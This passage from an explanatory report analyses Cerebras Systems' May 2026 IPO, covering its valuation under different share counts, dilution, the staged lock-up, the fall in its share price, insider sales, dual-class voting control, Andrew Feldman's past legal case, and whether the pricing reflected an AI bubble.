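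Weak controls matter particularly at Cerebras because some of its largest accounting entries depend on estimates. Its shares had no market price before the IPO, so it had to estimate what the G42 contract, the customer warrants and the employee awards were worth. The quarterly results since the listing are also unaudited. In its first-quarter announcement, Cerebras swapped the labels on two balance sheet lines, treasury stock and additional paid-in capital. The mistake did not affect the totals, and the labels are correct in the formal quarterly report.

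Cerebras does not yet need an outside auditor's opinion on its controls over financial reporting because it is an "emerging growth company", a legal category for newer and smaller issuers. It will lose that status after any year in which its revenue reaches $1.235 billion, which its plans imply for 2027.

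## What the company was worth

On 13 and 14 May 2026, Cerebras had a market value of about $40 billion to $108 billion, depending on the share price and share count used. The basic count covers existing shares, while the fully diluted count adds shares that options, stock awards and warrants could create.

| | Basic count, 215.1 million | Fully diluted count, 308.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $185 | $39.8 billion | $57.0 billion |
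| Opening trade, $350 | $75.3 billion | $107.8 billion |
| First close, $311.07 | $66.9 billion | $95.8 billion |

News outlets reported at least three valuations of Cerebras at the same closing price. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) gave $67 billion, which matches the basic share count. Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Surges 68% On Nasdaq Debut* gave about $95 billion, which implies roughly 305 million shares. Pipeline Road's *Cerebras Shares Close Up 68% at $311 on Nasdaq Debut* (2026) gave $86 billion without explaining it. That figure fits a share count that includes employees' awards and the over-allotment shares but not the OpenAI and Amazon warrants.

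### What the diluted count adds

Cerebras lists the possible extra shares in its prospectus.

| | Millions of shares |
|---|---|
| Basic count in the prospectus | 215.1 |
| Employees' stock options | 28.4 |
| Stock awards that employees had not yet earned | 15.7 |
| Founders' awards that depend on the share price | 9.0 |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 |
| Amazon's warrant | 2.7 |
| Shares issued early in 2026, mostly to G42 | 3.7 |
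| **Fully diluted count** | **308.0** |

The shares in the last item already existed at the IPO, but the basic count leaves them out because Cerebras based it on the shares outstanding at the end of 2025. Adding them and the 4.5 million over-allotment shares brings the total to about 223 million basic shares, worth $41.3 billion at the offer price.

The basic share count is the right one for comparing Cerebras with other listed companies, since data sites usually value companies that way. But it understates what investors were paying for the business, because Cerebras was almost certain to issue many of the extra shares. Employees, for example, had options to buy shares at an average price of $4.97.

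The fully diluted count is better for judging whether future sales justify the share price, but it has to rest on the same assumptions as the sales forecast. If the forecast leaves out OpenAI's option to order more computing, the count should leave out the roughly 14.6 million shares that OpenAI would earn by using it. Excluding those shares and the founders' awards leaves about 284 million shares, worth $52.6 billion at the offer price and $88.5 billion at the first day's closing price.

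### Price compared with sales

Cerebras was losing money on its operations, so its profit was little help in valuing it. Investors often value such companies using the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by a year's revenue. At the offer price, Cerebras was worth 78 times its 2025 revenue on the basic share count and 112 times on the diluted count.

The table compares Cerebras with Nvidia on two later dates. Nvidia's market values come from Equibles' *CBRS · Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026), and its revenue is for the year to January 2026. Cerebras's market value on each date is the closing price multiplied by the 237.6 million shares then outstanding.

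| Date | Company | Market value | Annual revenue | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cerebras, private round | $8.1 billion | $420 million | 19 |
| 13 May 2026 | Cerebras, offer price, basic | $39.8 billion | $510 million | 78 |
| 14 May 2026 | Cerebras, first close, diluted | $95.8 billion | $510 million | 188 |
| 19 August 2026 | Cerebras, basic | $51.2 billion | $510 million | 100 |
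| 19 August 2026 | Nvidia | $5.45 trillion | $216 billion | 25 |
| 4 November 2026 | Cerebras, basic | $21.8 billion | $510 million | 43 |
| 4 November 2026 | Nvidia | $4.95 trillion | $216 billion | 23 |

Cerebras's revenue grew 76% in its last full year and Nvidia's grew 65.5%, so faster growth doesn't explain much of the gap. Nvidia was also very profitable. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, had listed in March 2025 at only about 12 times its previous year's revenue.

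Cerebras's own ratio was 19 in September 2025, before it signed the OpenAI contract. The contract added nothing to 2025 revenue, so a ratio based on that year's revenue makes the shares look more expensive than they were. The diluted ratio at the offer price would have been 60 based on the roughly $950 million of core revenue that Cerebras later forecast for 2026.

Equibles put Cerebras's cash less debt at $5.82 billion, more than a quarter of its market value on 4 November. Investors were valuing the rest of the company at about $16 billion, or 31 times its 2025 revenue.

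### The revenue needed to justify $95 billion

A reverse valuation starts with the market price and works out how large the company would have to become. Suppose an investor values Cerebras at $95 billion, wants to earn 12% a year for four years and expects the shares to trade at 8 times sales at the end of that time:

revenue needed = value today × (1 + annual return)^years ÷ final price-to-sales ratio

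$95 billion × 1.12⁴ ÷ 8 = $18.7 billion

Cerebras would need about 37 times its 2025 revenue in the year to May 2030. That figure depends heavily on the final ratio of 8, which is a guess. The next table varies only that ratio, for buyers at the first close and at the offer price.

| Final price-to-sales ratio | Revenue needed from $95 billion | Revenue needed from $57 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $37.4 billion | $22.4 billion |
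| 8 | $18.7 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 12 | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 25, Nvidia's ratio in August 2026 | $6.0 billion | $3.6 billion |

A price of 8 times revenue is already generous. If Cerebras kept 25% of its revenue as net profit, its shares would trade at 32 times earnings, between Equibles's figures for Nvidia of 34.5 in August and 26 in November. But Cerebras expected a core gross margin of only 41% to 43% for 2026. To keep 25%, it would have to cover research, sales, administration and tax with the remaining 16% to 18% of revenue. In 2025 it spent 68% of revenue on research, sales and administration.

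Cerebras's signed contracts covered only part of the revenue needed. At the end of 2025, they were worth $24.6 billion, and the company estimated when it would record the revenue:

| Period | Share of the total | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
| After 2029 | 42% | $10.3 billion |

The contracts would bring in an average of $5.3 billion a year in 2028 and 2029, less than a third of the $18.7 billion. Even if Cerebras recorded the whole $10.6 billion in 2029, it would need another $8 billion from new orders.

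OpenAI could supply most of that by using its option to order more computing. At the original price per megawatt, 2 gigawatts would bring in $13 billion to $18 billion a year if each stage of the contract lasted three or four years. The first day's closing price was therefore defensible only if OpenAI would more than double its order, Cerebras could build everything on time and its profit margins would improve a lot.

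The company's near-term plans looked much more secure. Its forecast for 2026 and its plan to triple revenue in 2027 add up to about $3.8 billion over the two years, close to the $3.7 billion expected from contracts it had signed by the end of 2025. The match is inexact because core revenue leaves out some charges that the contracts include, but Cerebras mostly needed to deliver what it had already sold. Reaching $18.7 billion would take much larger orders. The midpoint of its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, $320 million, comes to only $1.28 billion a year.

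### Estimates of a fair price

Investors had few published estimates of a fair price when the shares first traded. Analysts at underwriting banks customarily wait 25 days after a listing to publish research. Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* still showed no analyst price target in late May.

Private investors had paid $89.01 a share in the Series H round early in 2026. Cerebras used almost the same figure, $90.23, to value G42's April warrant in its accounts.

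The offer price was about twice what the Series H investors had paid weeks earlier. Part of the difference was reasonable, because private shares are hard to sell and nobody could be sure that the IPO would go ahead. Neither fact seems enough to explain a doubling in that time, and Cerebras had already announced its OpenAI contract when those investors bought. By late November, the market price had fallen back to about what they had paid.

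### Dilution

The prospectus warned buyers in the IPO of "immediate dilution" of $155.49 a share. This figure compares the price they paid with the company's net tangible book value, which is its physical and financial assets minus its debts and other liabilities:

$185.00 − $29.51 = $155.49

After the offering, Cerebras would have about $6.35 billion of net tangible assets, or $29.51 for each of its 215.1 million shares. The new investors' money would raise net tangible assets per share by $24.44, from $5.07 before the offering.

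The $155.49 gap between the offer price and book value per share mainly shows how little of the offer price investors could expect to recover if the business failed. It was not a loss to buyers, because book value leaves out most of what they were paying for, including the chip designs, the engineers and the profit Cerebras might earn from its contracts.

According to the prospectus, new investors put in 85.5% of the money for 13.9% of the shares. That seems to overstate their contribution. The prospectus says existing shareholders had paid $938.6 million, but that is exactly the company's book value before the offering, which years of losses had reduced. Cerebras's balance sheet valued its preferred shares alone at $1.93 billion. If existing shareholders paid that amount, new investors still contributed about 74% of the money.

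New shares would also reduce each holder's stake. Someone who owned 1% of the basic count would own about 0.7% of the fully diluted count. Cerebras had set aside up to 46.2 million more shares for future employee awards and share purchases, and that number could rise every year. Issuing all of them would increase the diluted count by another 15% and raise the revenue target in the reverse valuation from $18.7 billion to about $21.5 billion.

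### The lock-up and its staged releases

A lock-up keeps existing shareholders from selling large numbers of shares just after an IPO. Holders of about 71% of Cerebras's shares and share rights signed lock-up agreements with the underwriters. Nearly all other holders had similar restrictions in their agreements with Cerebras.

Cerebras released shares from its lock-up in stages, whereas many lock-ups end all at once after 180 days. This spread out the possible selling and let most holders sell some shares earlier. Three of the stages depended on its quarterly results, so that investors would have new figures before more shares reached the market.

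| Date in 2026 | Maximum number released | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 2.5 million | Employees below executive rank |
| 15 May | 2.5 million | Employees below executive rank |
| 25 June, after first-quarter results | 27.7 million | Directors, officers and outside investors |
| 14 August, after second-quarter results | 36.4 million | All groups |
| 19 August, 2 and 16 September | 14.6 million each time | All groups |
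| 30 September, 14 and 28 October | 19.4 million each time | All groups |
| 9 November | About 47 million (estimate) | All remaining holders |

The lock-up ended on 9 November because the 180 days ran out before Cerebras published its third-quarter results. The estimate for that date comes from the percentages in the prospectus, under which most holders could sell about 78.5% of their shares before then.

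By the end of October, the number of shares that investors could trade had risen from 37 million on the first day to as many as 206 million. The law still limited how much directors and large shareholders could sell. In any three months, each could sell up to 1% of the Class A shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever was greater. More than 8 million shares changed hands on an average day in the autumn, so the limit still allowed large sales.

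### The share price after the first day

The price fell well before most holders could sell. YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* (2026) shows a close of $201.01 on 5 June, 35% below the first day's close. By then the lock-up had released only 5 million shares. The table combines daily closes with month-end prices from Digrin's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with $185 | Events around that date |
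|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $311.07 | +68% | First day of trading |
| 15 May | $279.72 | +51% | Second employee release |
| End of May | $236.99 | +28% | |
| 5 June | $201.01 | +9% | |
| End of June | $221.00 | +19% | Results on 23 June, release on 25 June |
| End of July | $198.71 | +7% | |
| 12 August | About $262 | +42% | Results after the close |
| 19 August | $215.69 | +17% | Releases on 14 and 19 August |
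| End of August | $184.24 | −0.4% | |
| End of September | $177.65 | −4% | Releases on 2, 16 and 30 September |
| End of October | $109.18 | −41% | Releases on 14 and 28 October |
| 4 November | $91.85 | −50% | |
| About 25 November | $88.78 | −52% | Results on 12 November |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% | |
| 1 December | About $117 | −37% | Nvidia partnership |

A share split did not cause the fall. In a split, a company divides each share into several cheaper ones, and data sites adjust the older prices to match. Digrin's adjusted and unadjusted prices are the same for every month.

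The shares fell after the June and August results, even though Cerebras had beaten its second-quarter forecast. SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) reported the August fall. The price had risen about a third in the first eight trading days of that month, so investors were probably expecting even more. Another 36.4 million shares became available two days after the results. Within a week, the shares had lost 17.7%.

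The worst fall came in the 20 trading days to 4 November, when Cerebras shares lost 47.5% and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost 1.3%. Up to 38.8 million shares came out of lock-up during those weeks, equal to about four and a half days of normal trading. Nvidia's shares also fell, and on 11 November they were about 29% below their October peak, according to EconoTimes. Investors were therefore selling other AI chip shares too, although Cerebras fell much further.

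The share price rose 12.7% between the closes on 6 and 11 November as the lock-up ended, although this final stage probably released more shares than any earlier one. Traders had known the latest possible date since May, so anyone who expected a fall could have sold earlier. The timing suggests that the releases alone do not explain the earlier decline, though they did end the scarcity that had helped push the price above $300.

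They also gave short sellers more shares to borrow. Equibles recorded 12.9 million shares sold short in August and 19.9 million, or 8.4% of all shares, in early November.

The shares rose 17% in one day on the November results, but by about 25 November they were below their price on the day before the announcement. They recovered to $99.56 on 30 November, as EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026) reported. The next day, they rose as high as about $126 on news of the Nvidia partnership and closed near $117.

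At that price, Cerebras was worth about $27.7 billion based on its basic share count and $36.5 billion fully diluted. For a buyer to earn the same 12% annual return on the fully diluted value, with a final price-to-sales ratio of 8, Cerebras would need annual revenue of about $7.2 billion in four years. Contracts signed by the end of 2025 could supply most of that revenue, if Cerebras delivered on time and OpenAI could pay.

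## Andrew Feldman's shares, control and statements

Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive and chairman, held about 10.1 million shares after the IPO, or 4.6% of the company, according to the prospectus. Sean Lie, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held about 5.3 million, or 2.4%. Both figures include stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Feldman's options covered about 2.5 million shares, which he could have bought for roughly $9 million. The table shows the value of both holdings at the IPO, before any later sales.

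| Share price | Feldman | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $185 | $1.88 billion | $0.99 billion |
| First close, $311.07 | $3.16 billion | $1.66 billion |
| 20 November 2026, $82.67 | $0.84 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 1 December 2026, about $117 | $1.19 billion | $0.63 billion |

The $3.2 billion in Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026) matches the value at the first close.

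Feldman and Lie received none of the IPO money because Cerebras sold only new shares and the proceeds went to the company. The lock-up also stopped both men from selling shares on the first day. By 20 November, their paper wealth had fallen by three-quarters.

A few executives had sold shares before the listing. In December 2025, Cerebras bought back 27,599 shares each from its finance chief, Robert Komin, and its operating chief, Dhiraj Mallick, at $36.23 a share. Each received about $1.0 million for shares that would have been worth $5.1 million at the offer price. The company had also allowed some executives, whom it doesn't name, to sell shares privately since 2023.

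### What insiders have sold since the IPO

The day after pricing the IPO, Cerebras registered 6.8 million shares that current and former directors, officers, employees and consultants could resell. Cerebras' *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) allows them to sell the shares but doesn't show how many they sold. Executives' sales appear in forms they must file with the SEC within two business days of a trade.

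Feldman sold 237,559 shares on 21 August for about $47.3 million, according to Cerebras' *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). He got all of them by exercising options the same day, which cost him about $1.5 million. He also gave 50,000 shares to a charitable fund. Cerebras filed a similar form for Lie, who sold 726,540 shares on 20 and 21 August for about $151 million and gave away another 213,074.

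Feldman made two smaller sales. The first, in August, covered tax on stock awards, according to InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling*. InsiderTrades reported that he made the second on 4 September.

| Seller | Date in 2026 | Shares | Average price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 20–21 August | 726,540 | $208 | $151.1 million |
| Feldman | August, for tax | 26,644 | $222 | $5.9 million |
| Feldman | 21 August | 237,559 | $199 | $47.3 million |
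| Feldman | 4 September | 37,441 | $210 | $7.9 million |

These sales came to about 3% of Feldman's holding at the IPO and 14% of Lie's. Both men sold at prices far above those of late November, but this is weak evidence that they expected the fall, because they had set the terms of their large August sales in trading plans adopted on 20 May, less than a week after the listing. Executives use such plans as a defense against accusations of insider trading. SEC rules require them to wait at least 90 days before selling under one, and in this case the wait ended on 18 August.

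Johansen's *Insider Selling* (2026) reported that Mallick sold 396,000 shares for $80.8 million on 29 September. The details are doubtful, because the article also gives 396,000 as the number of shares Mallick had left. Four insiders sold another $9.0 million of shares in November, according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS* (2026).

### The founders' performance awards

Feldman's salary was $450,000 in 2025, and his bonus was $487,500. Most of the rest of his pay came in shares. In February 2026 the board gave him 743,902 stock awards that depend only on staying in the job, and gave Lie 495,426. The board did this partly to bring their stakes into line with those of the top 10% of comparable executives at similar companies.

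The board also granted a much larger set of awards, 5.7 million for Feldman and 3.3 million for Lie, that depend on Cerebras's market value. They pay out in three equal parts, each with its own target. The last two columns show the share price needed to meet each target, depending on which shares are counted.

| Market value target | Feldman | Lie | Price needed, all 237.6 million shares | Price needed, 34.5 million Class A shares |
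|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $316 | $2,174 |
| $150 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $631 | $4,348 |
| $250 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $1,052 | $7,246 |

Under the prospectus terms, only Class A shares, the class Cerebras sold in the IPO, count toward the market value test. Almost all the other shares were Class B, which turn into Class A when their holders sell them. The measured value therefore rises as early investors sell, even if the share price stays the same. OpenAI's warrant has a similar test that includes every class, so the board may not have intended the narrower wording here.

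Cerebras has met none of the targets on either count. The awards could not pay out before mid-November, six months after the offering closed, and the test uses an average over 90 trading days. The highest close in the table of prices for that period was about $262, and at that price all the shares would be worth $62 billion. Feldman and Lie have until May 2035 to meet the targets, and each normally loses any unearned awards if he leaves the job.

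Feldman may not have needed the extra incentive. If the share price rose from $117 to $316, his holding from the IPO would gain about $2.0 billion, and the first part of the performance award would add about $600 million.

### Ownership and control

Ownership is a claim on a company's value. Someone who owns 5% of the shares gets 5% of any dividend, and 5% of the price if another company buys the business. Control is the power to make decisions, which shareholders have mainly through electing the directors. The two go together when every share has one vote, but Cerebras has three classes of shares:

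- Class A, which the public buys, has one vote per share.
- Class B, which the founders, employees and early investors received, has 20 votes per share.
- Class N, which G42 holds and OpenAI can earn, has no votes.

After the offering there were 185.3 million Class B shares and 30 million Class A shares, so Class B had 99.2% of the votes:

185.3 million × 20 ÷ (185.3 million × 20 + 30 million × 1) = 99.2%

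| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| Benchmark | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| Foundation Capital | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Eclipse | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Alpha Wave | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Feldman | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Lie | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| All buyers in the IPO | About 14% | 0.8% |

Feldman does not have enough votes to control Cerebras. The venture capital firms Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse together have 24.8% of the votes, more than four times Feldman's share. With the investment firms Fidelity and Alpha Wave, they have 42.2%. Each of the three venture firms also has a partner on the six-member board. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, is a partner in the company that manages about two-thirds of Alpha Wave's Cerebras shares.

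The balance could change as early investors sell, because each share they sell drops from 20 votes to one. If everyone except Feldman and Lie sold, and the two kept the roughly 12 million Class B shares they had at the IPO, not counting options, they would own about 5% of the company but have about 54% of the votes. The performance awards, which pay out in Class B stock, would increase their share further.

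A founder's Class B shares convert to Class A if the founder dies, or six months after the founder has left both the company and its board. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last of four founders (Feldman, Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker) leaves. There is no fixed date by which they must convert.

Other rules make it hard to replace the board quickly. Only two of the six directors stand for election each year, starting in 2027 with Feldman and Paul Auvil, a former finance chief of VMware. Shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, such as misconduct, and can't call a special meeting.

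### Arguments for and against unequal votes

Supporters of unequal voting rights usually argue that they let managers pursue long projects without worrying that impatient shareholders will replace them or that a rival will buy the company while its shares are cheap. A takeover was a realistic worry for Cerebras by November, when its shares had lost more than half their value since the IPO. The company argues that its takeover defenses would also help it get better terms from an unwelcome bidder.

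Cerebras's own history only partly supports the first argument. The company spent years on a product with few buyers, and its investors kept funding it even though they had far more votes than Feldman. But those private investors had chosen a long project and couldn't easily sell, while public shareholders can sell on any trading day.

The main objection is that people with many votes and few shares bear little of the cost of their decisions. If Feldman and Lie had 54% of the votes and 5% of the shares, a decision that cost the company $100 million would cost them only about $5 million. They could still profit from it if it brought them $10 million in other benefits, such as higher pay, and the other shareholders couldn't outvote them. Directors have legal duties that limit such behavior, but shareholders may have to go to court to enforce them.

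This risk was small at the IPO because Class B holders owned about 85% of the company and would have borne most of the losses from their own mistakes. It grows as the venture firms sell their shares. A fixed end date for the extra votes would have removed much of the risk while still protecting the company in its first years after the IPO.

### Feldman's career and the Riverstone case

Feldman grew up on the campus of Stanford University, according to Bloomberg, and studied economics, political science and business there. He rose through marketing jobs, unlike Lie, who trained as an engineer. He worked at two networking companies, Riverstone Networks from 2000 to 2003 and Force10 Networks until 2006, and then ran SeaMicro from 2007. After AMD bought SeaMicro in 2012, he stayed on as a vice president until 2014.

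Cerebras discloses in its prospectus two legal cases from Feldman's time at Riverstone. In the first, *SEC v. Pereira*, Feldman was one of six defendants. The SEC alleged that he "negotiated, reviewed, approved, or was otherwise aware of" sales in 2001 and 2002 that Riverstone accounted for improperly, and that he aided and abetted the company in violating securities laws. Feldman settled in 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement permanently barred him from violating federal securities laws and required him to pay $289,507 plus interest.

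The second was a criminal case over the same alleged facts. Feldman pleaded guilty in December 2007 to one count of circumventing a company's accounting controls and received three years of probation and a $5,000 fine.

The conviction matters to investors because the chief executive of a listed company must certify its accounts. The events took place more than 20 years before the IPO, and SEC rules generally require companies to disclose only such cases from the past ten years.

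### What Feldman told investors

The prospectus opens with a letter from Feldman and the four other founders. They describe two early bets, that AI would need purpose-built chips and that modifying existing designs would not be enough. They call both bets "contrarian" and say both "turned out to be right."

The second claim is overstated. Nvidia adapted its graphics chips for AI and still dominates the market. Cerebras has shown only that a new design can be faster at one important task.

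The founders repeat the claim that Cerebras is up to 15 times faster than GPUs, a much larger lead than independent tests found over the next fastest services. They also write that Cerebras has been more than 1,000 times faster on "some more exotic workloads", but don't identify them in the letter. To argue that customers will never return to slow AI, they ask how much they would have to pay a reader to go back to slow internet. The comparison leaves out price, since some customers would accept a slower answer that costs much less.

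The founders call wafer-scale integration a "moat", a lasting defense against competitors. No rival sells a comparable chip, but Cerebras's market is less protected than its method because Nvidia can compete on speed through its deal with Groq.

The letter does not mention G42 or MBZUAI, which provided most of the revenue in 2025. Under the heading "Selected by the Leaders", the founders name only OpenAI and Amazon, which had contributed almost nothing to sales by then. They also write that existing customers "reordered, then reordered again". Revenue from G42 fell by about half in 2025, although MBZUAI's purchases more than made up for the drop. Cerebras discloses the customer figures elsewhere in the prospectus, but someone who read only the letter would get the wrong idea of who its main customers were.

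Feldman wrote on LinkedIn that the IPO was delayed because the business had improved. This was only partly right, since revenue and the operating loss both grew strongly in 2025.

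## Whether the price was a sign of an AI bubble

The word "bubble" has at least three meanings that investors can test, and the price of Cerebras shares in May 2026 fits some of them better than others:

- Overpricing: the price is above any reasonable estimate of what the company's future earnings are worth.
- Resale buying: people buy mainly because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price.
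- A predictable crash: the price has risen so far that a large fall is likely, and investors could know this beforehand.

The economist Robert Shiller describes resale buying in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000). In his account, rising prices attract attention, stories spread about why the rise makes sense, and new buyers join in despite their doubts because they see others getting rich. Eugene Fama, who shared a Nobel prize with Shiller in 2013, distrusts the idea of bubbles and asks its supporters to show that the crash was predictable. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes his Nobel lecture, where he defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

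A share can meet one definition of a bubble and fail the others. Suppose a share trades at $100 when careful estimates value it at $40 to $70. It is overpriced, but if its buyers sincerely believe a forecast that makes it worth $120, they are not buying for resale. And if similar shares have kept rising about as often as they have crashed, nobody could have known that this one would fall.

### How often crashes follow sharp rises

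To test Fama's view, Greenwood and colleagues looked for US industries since 1928 whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, 21 of which were followed by a crash, defined as a fall in prices of at least 40% within two years. The table also includes the figure for a randomly chosen two-year period, from Advisor Perspectives (2017).

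| Industry's lead over the market in the previous two years | Chance of a crash in the next two |
|---|---|
| Any (random period) | 14% |
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

Fama was still right about average returns, which were about the same after these sharp rises as for the whole market. Some industries kept going up, such as health companies, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then gained over 65% a year for another three years. Even in the cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average after meeting the test and took an average of six months to peak, so someone who bet against these industries straight away would have lost a lot of money before the crash.

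The 40 cases are also fewer than they look, because four of them were parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s.

Chip shares had risen steeply by the time Cerebras listed. Shetti and colleagues reported that the Dow Jones US Semiconductors Index had returned more than 107% in a year, compared with about 26% for the S&P 500, a lead of about 81 percentage points. If chip shares had only matched the market the year before, their two-year lead would have been between the 50-point and 100-point rows of the table, unless the market had risen by about a quarter or more that year.

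Greenwood and colleagues also found that the price rises most likely to end in a crash were abrupt, came with many new share issues and were larger for newer companies than for older ones. The chip rally had at least the first two traits. Rapid sales growth, which supporters of AI shares often cite, did not help distinguish the US industries that crashed from those that didn't.

These odds are for whole industries. A single company's shares fall by 40% far more often, so the table is little help in estimating how likely Cerebras itself was to crash.

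### Warnings and replies in May 2026

On the first day of trading, Jim Cramer, host of CNBC's *Mad Money*, told viewers not to chase the shares. "At these levels, it's too rich for me," he said, according to CNBC. Cramer thought buyers at that price were assuming that revenue would multiply fairly quickly, which he called a leap of faith. He also drew a comparison with the dot-com boom, saying "I can't go back to 1999. You shouldn't either," according to Insider Monkey.

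Nicholas Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told Reuters that the offer price of $185 looked reasonable, at 5.8 times expected 2028 sales and 12.8 times expected EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). But Smith found the opening price of $350 "quite high even out to 2028". On the same forecast, that price would be about 12 times 2028 sales.

Smith's two ratios imply that EBITDA would reach about 45% of sales in 2028, a big improvement for a company that had an operating loss in 2025. EBITDA also leaves out depreciation, one of the largest costs of renting out computers. Even the case for $185 therefore relied on an optimistic forecast.

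Crowdability's *Cerebras Just IPO'd*, published when the shares had fallen to about $240, warned that the sector "appears to be in a bubble". Crowdability promotes investments in private companies, so it had an interest in putting readers off public ones. IPO Candy, a site that covers new listings, wrote that deals like OpenAI's loan to Cerebras remind many people of the 1999 internet bubble, but with "some major differences".

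Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, warned about the whole sector. On 27 May Burry wrote that share sales by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could raise as much, adjusted for inflation, as about 300 internet and technology IPOs did in 2000, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Compares OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX IPO Hype To Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). A week later he pointed out that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had risen 92% in two months, compared with 99% in the two months before the market peaked in March 2000, according to Suresh's *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu* (2026). Burry had bet that chip shares would fall.

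Feldman rejected the comparison with speculation, telling Nolan and Goldman in their interview that Cerebras was not building in the hope that customers would come, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had "vastly more demand for their offering than they have compute". The Miami Herald reported that Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the listing a watershed and said the AI build-out was only in "the third inning", about a third of the way through a baseball game. David Yakobovitch, whose firm DataPower Capital had bought Cerebras shares a few months earlier, told Morningstar that the market had "very much underestimated" the company.

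Feldman and Yakobovitch owned shares, and Ives was talking about AI spending in general. None of the three estimated the earnings that would justify a price of $311 or $350.

### The argument for a bubble

The critics' points combine into one argument:

1. The price required growth that few companies have achieved.
2. The customers' spending depended on money raised from investors.
3. People who bought at $350 were not relying on estimates of earnings.
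4. Therefore the price was a bubble.

The claim about growth in Futurum's *Cerebras’ $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity* is right for the first day's market prices. The paper gives no figures for other companies, but Nvidia offers a comparison. Nvidia's revenue grew about eightfold in the three years to January 2026, roughly doubling each year. Cerebras would have to multiply its revenue by about 2.3 every year for more than four years to reach the $18.7 billion that a buyer at the first day's closing price needed by 2030. It would start from a much smaller base, which makes fast growth easier at first.

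Cerebras's supporters could reply that customers had already signed for much of this growth. Futurum describes OpenAI's contract as take-or-pay, meaning OpenAI must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. In 2028 and 2029, Cerebras's contracts would bring in almost half of the annual revenue that a buyer at $185 needed, but less than a third of what a buyer at $311 needed. The contracts are therefore a good defense of the offer price but not of the market price.

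Futurum's own estimate makes the market price hard to defend. Futurum values Cerebras at 17 times an estimated $5.5 billion of revenue in 2028, or $93.5 billion, slightly less than the company's value at the first close. At that valuation, a buyer that day would make no money in more than two years. To earn 12% a year, the buyer would need the shares to trade at about 23 times sales at the end of 2028.

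Burry also disputes that long contracts make a boom safer. He argued that long contracts for memory chips encourage companies to keep building after demand has weakened, and called them "the feature that will become the bug". The same could happen with computing capacity, because OpenAI and its competitors are all ordering years ahead based on similar forecasts.

The claim that Cerebras's customers were paying with investors' money is wrong for the revenue the company had already earned, most of which came from two institutions in Abu Dhabi. It fits future revenue much better, because OpenAI accounted for about four-fifths of the orders and relied on outside funding, though Amazon could pay for Cerebras machines from its own profits.

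Feldman's reply that demand for computing exceeds supply is good evidence that OpenAI would use the machines, but weaker evidence that it could pay for them. A company can attract high demand by selling below cost, and it will still fail when its investors stop covering the losses. Comparing what OpenAI's customers pay for each unit of computing with what that unit costs would give better evidence. Relying on investors does not in itself make spending unsound, since Cerebras did so for years before its chips found a market.

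The claim about what buyers at $350 were thinking is the hardest to check. It is plausible, because no bank had published an earnings estimate and many of the buyers had just watched the price nearly double. But a very optimistic buyer could have justified the price. On the same assumptions as before, $350 required about $21 billion of annual revenue in four years, and OpenAI could have provided most of that by using its full option. Price data alone can't distinguish such a buyer from one who hoped to sell the next morning.

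Another explanation is that so few shares were tradable that the most optimistic investors set the price, even if they all relied on earnings forecasts. This is a good reply to the claim that buyers were irrational or were speculating on resale, but it does not make the price reasonable, because it implies that most investors thought the shares were worth less.

Even if all three premises were true, whether the price was a sign of a bubble would depend on how "bubble" is defined. The shortage of shares and the high growth needed to justify prices of $311 and $350 suggest that the stock was overpriced at those levels. The evidence that investors bought shares to resell them is mostly circumstantial. The case for a bubble is much weaker at the $185 offer price, because signed contracts covered a large part of the required growth and a skeptical analyst found the price reasonable.

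### What the later fall adds

Cerebras shares fell 73% to $82.67 between the first close and 20 November. People expect a fall that large when a bubble bursts, but it could also have other causes.

Disappointment with the company was one reason the shares fell after the August results. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that the backlog had stayed at about $25 billion. A quarter without backlog growth mattered more for Cerebras than it would for most companies, because the May prices made sense only if OpenAI or someone else placed very large new orders. Releases of locked-up shares had also ended the shortage that helped push the price up.

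Cerebras raised its 2026 sales forecast by about 10% between June and November, while its share price more than halved. Investors were therefore paying much less for each dollar of expected sales. This fits overpricing in May better than it fits bad news about current business, although investors may also have become more worried about whether OpenAI would pay for its later orders.

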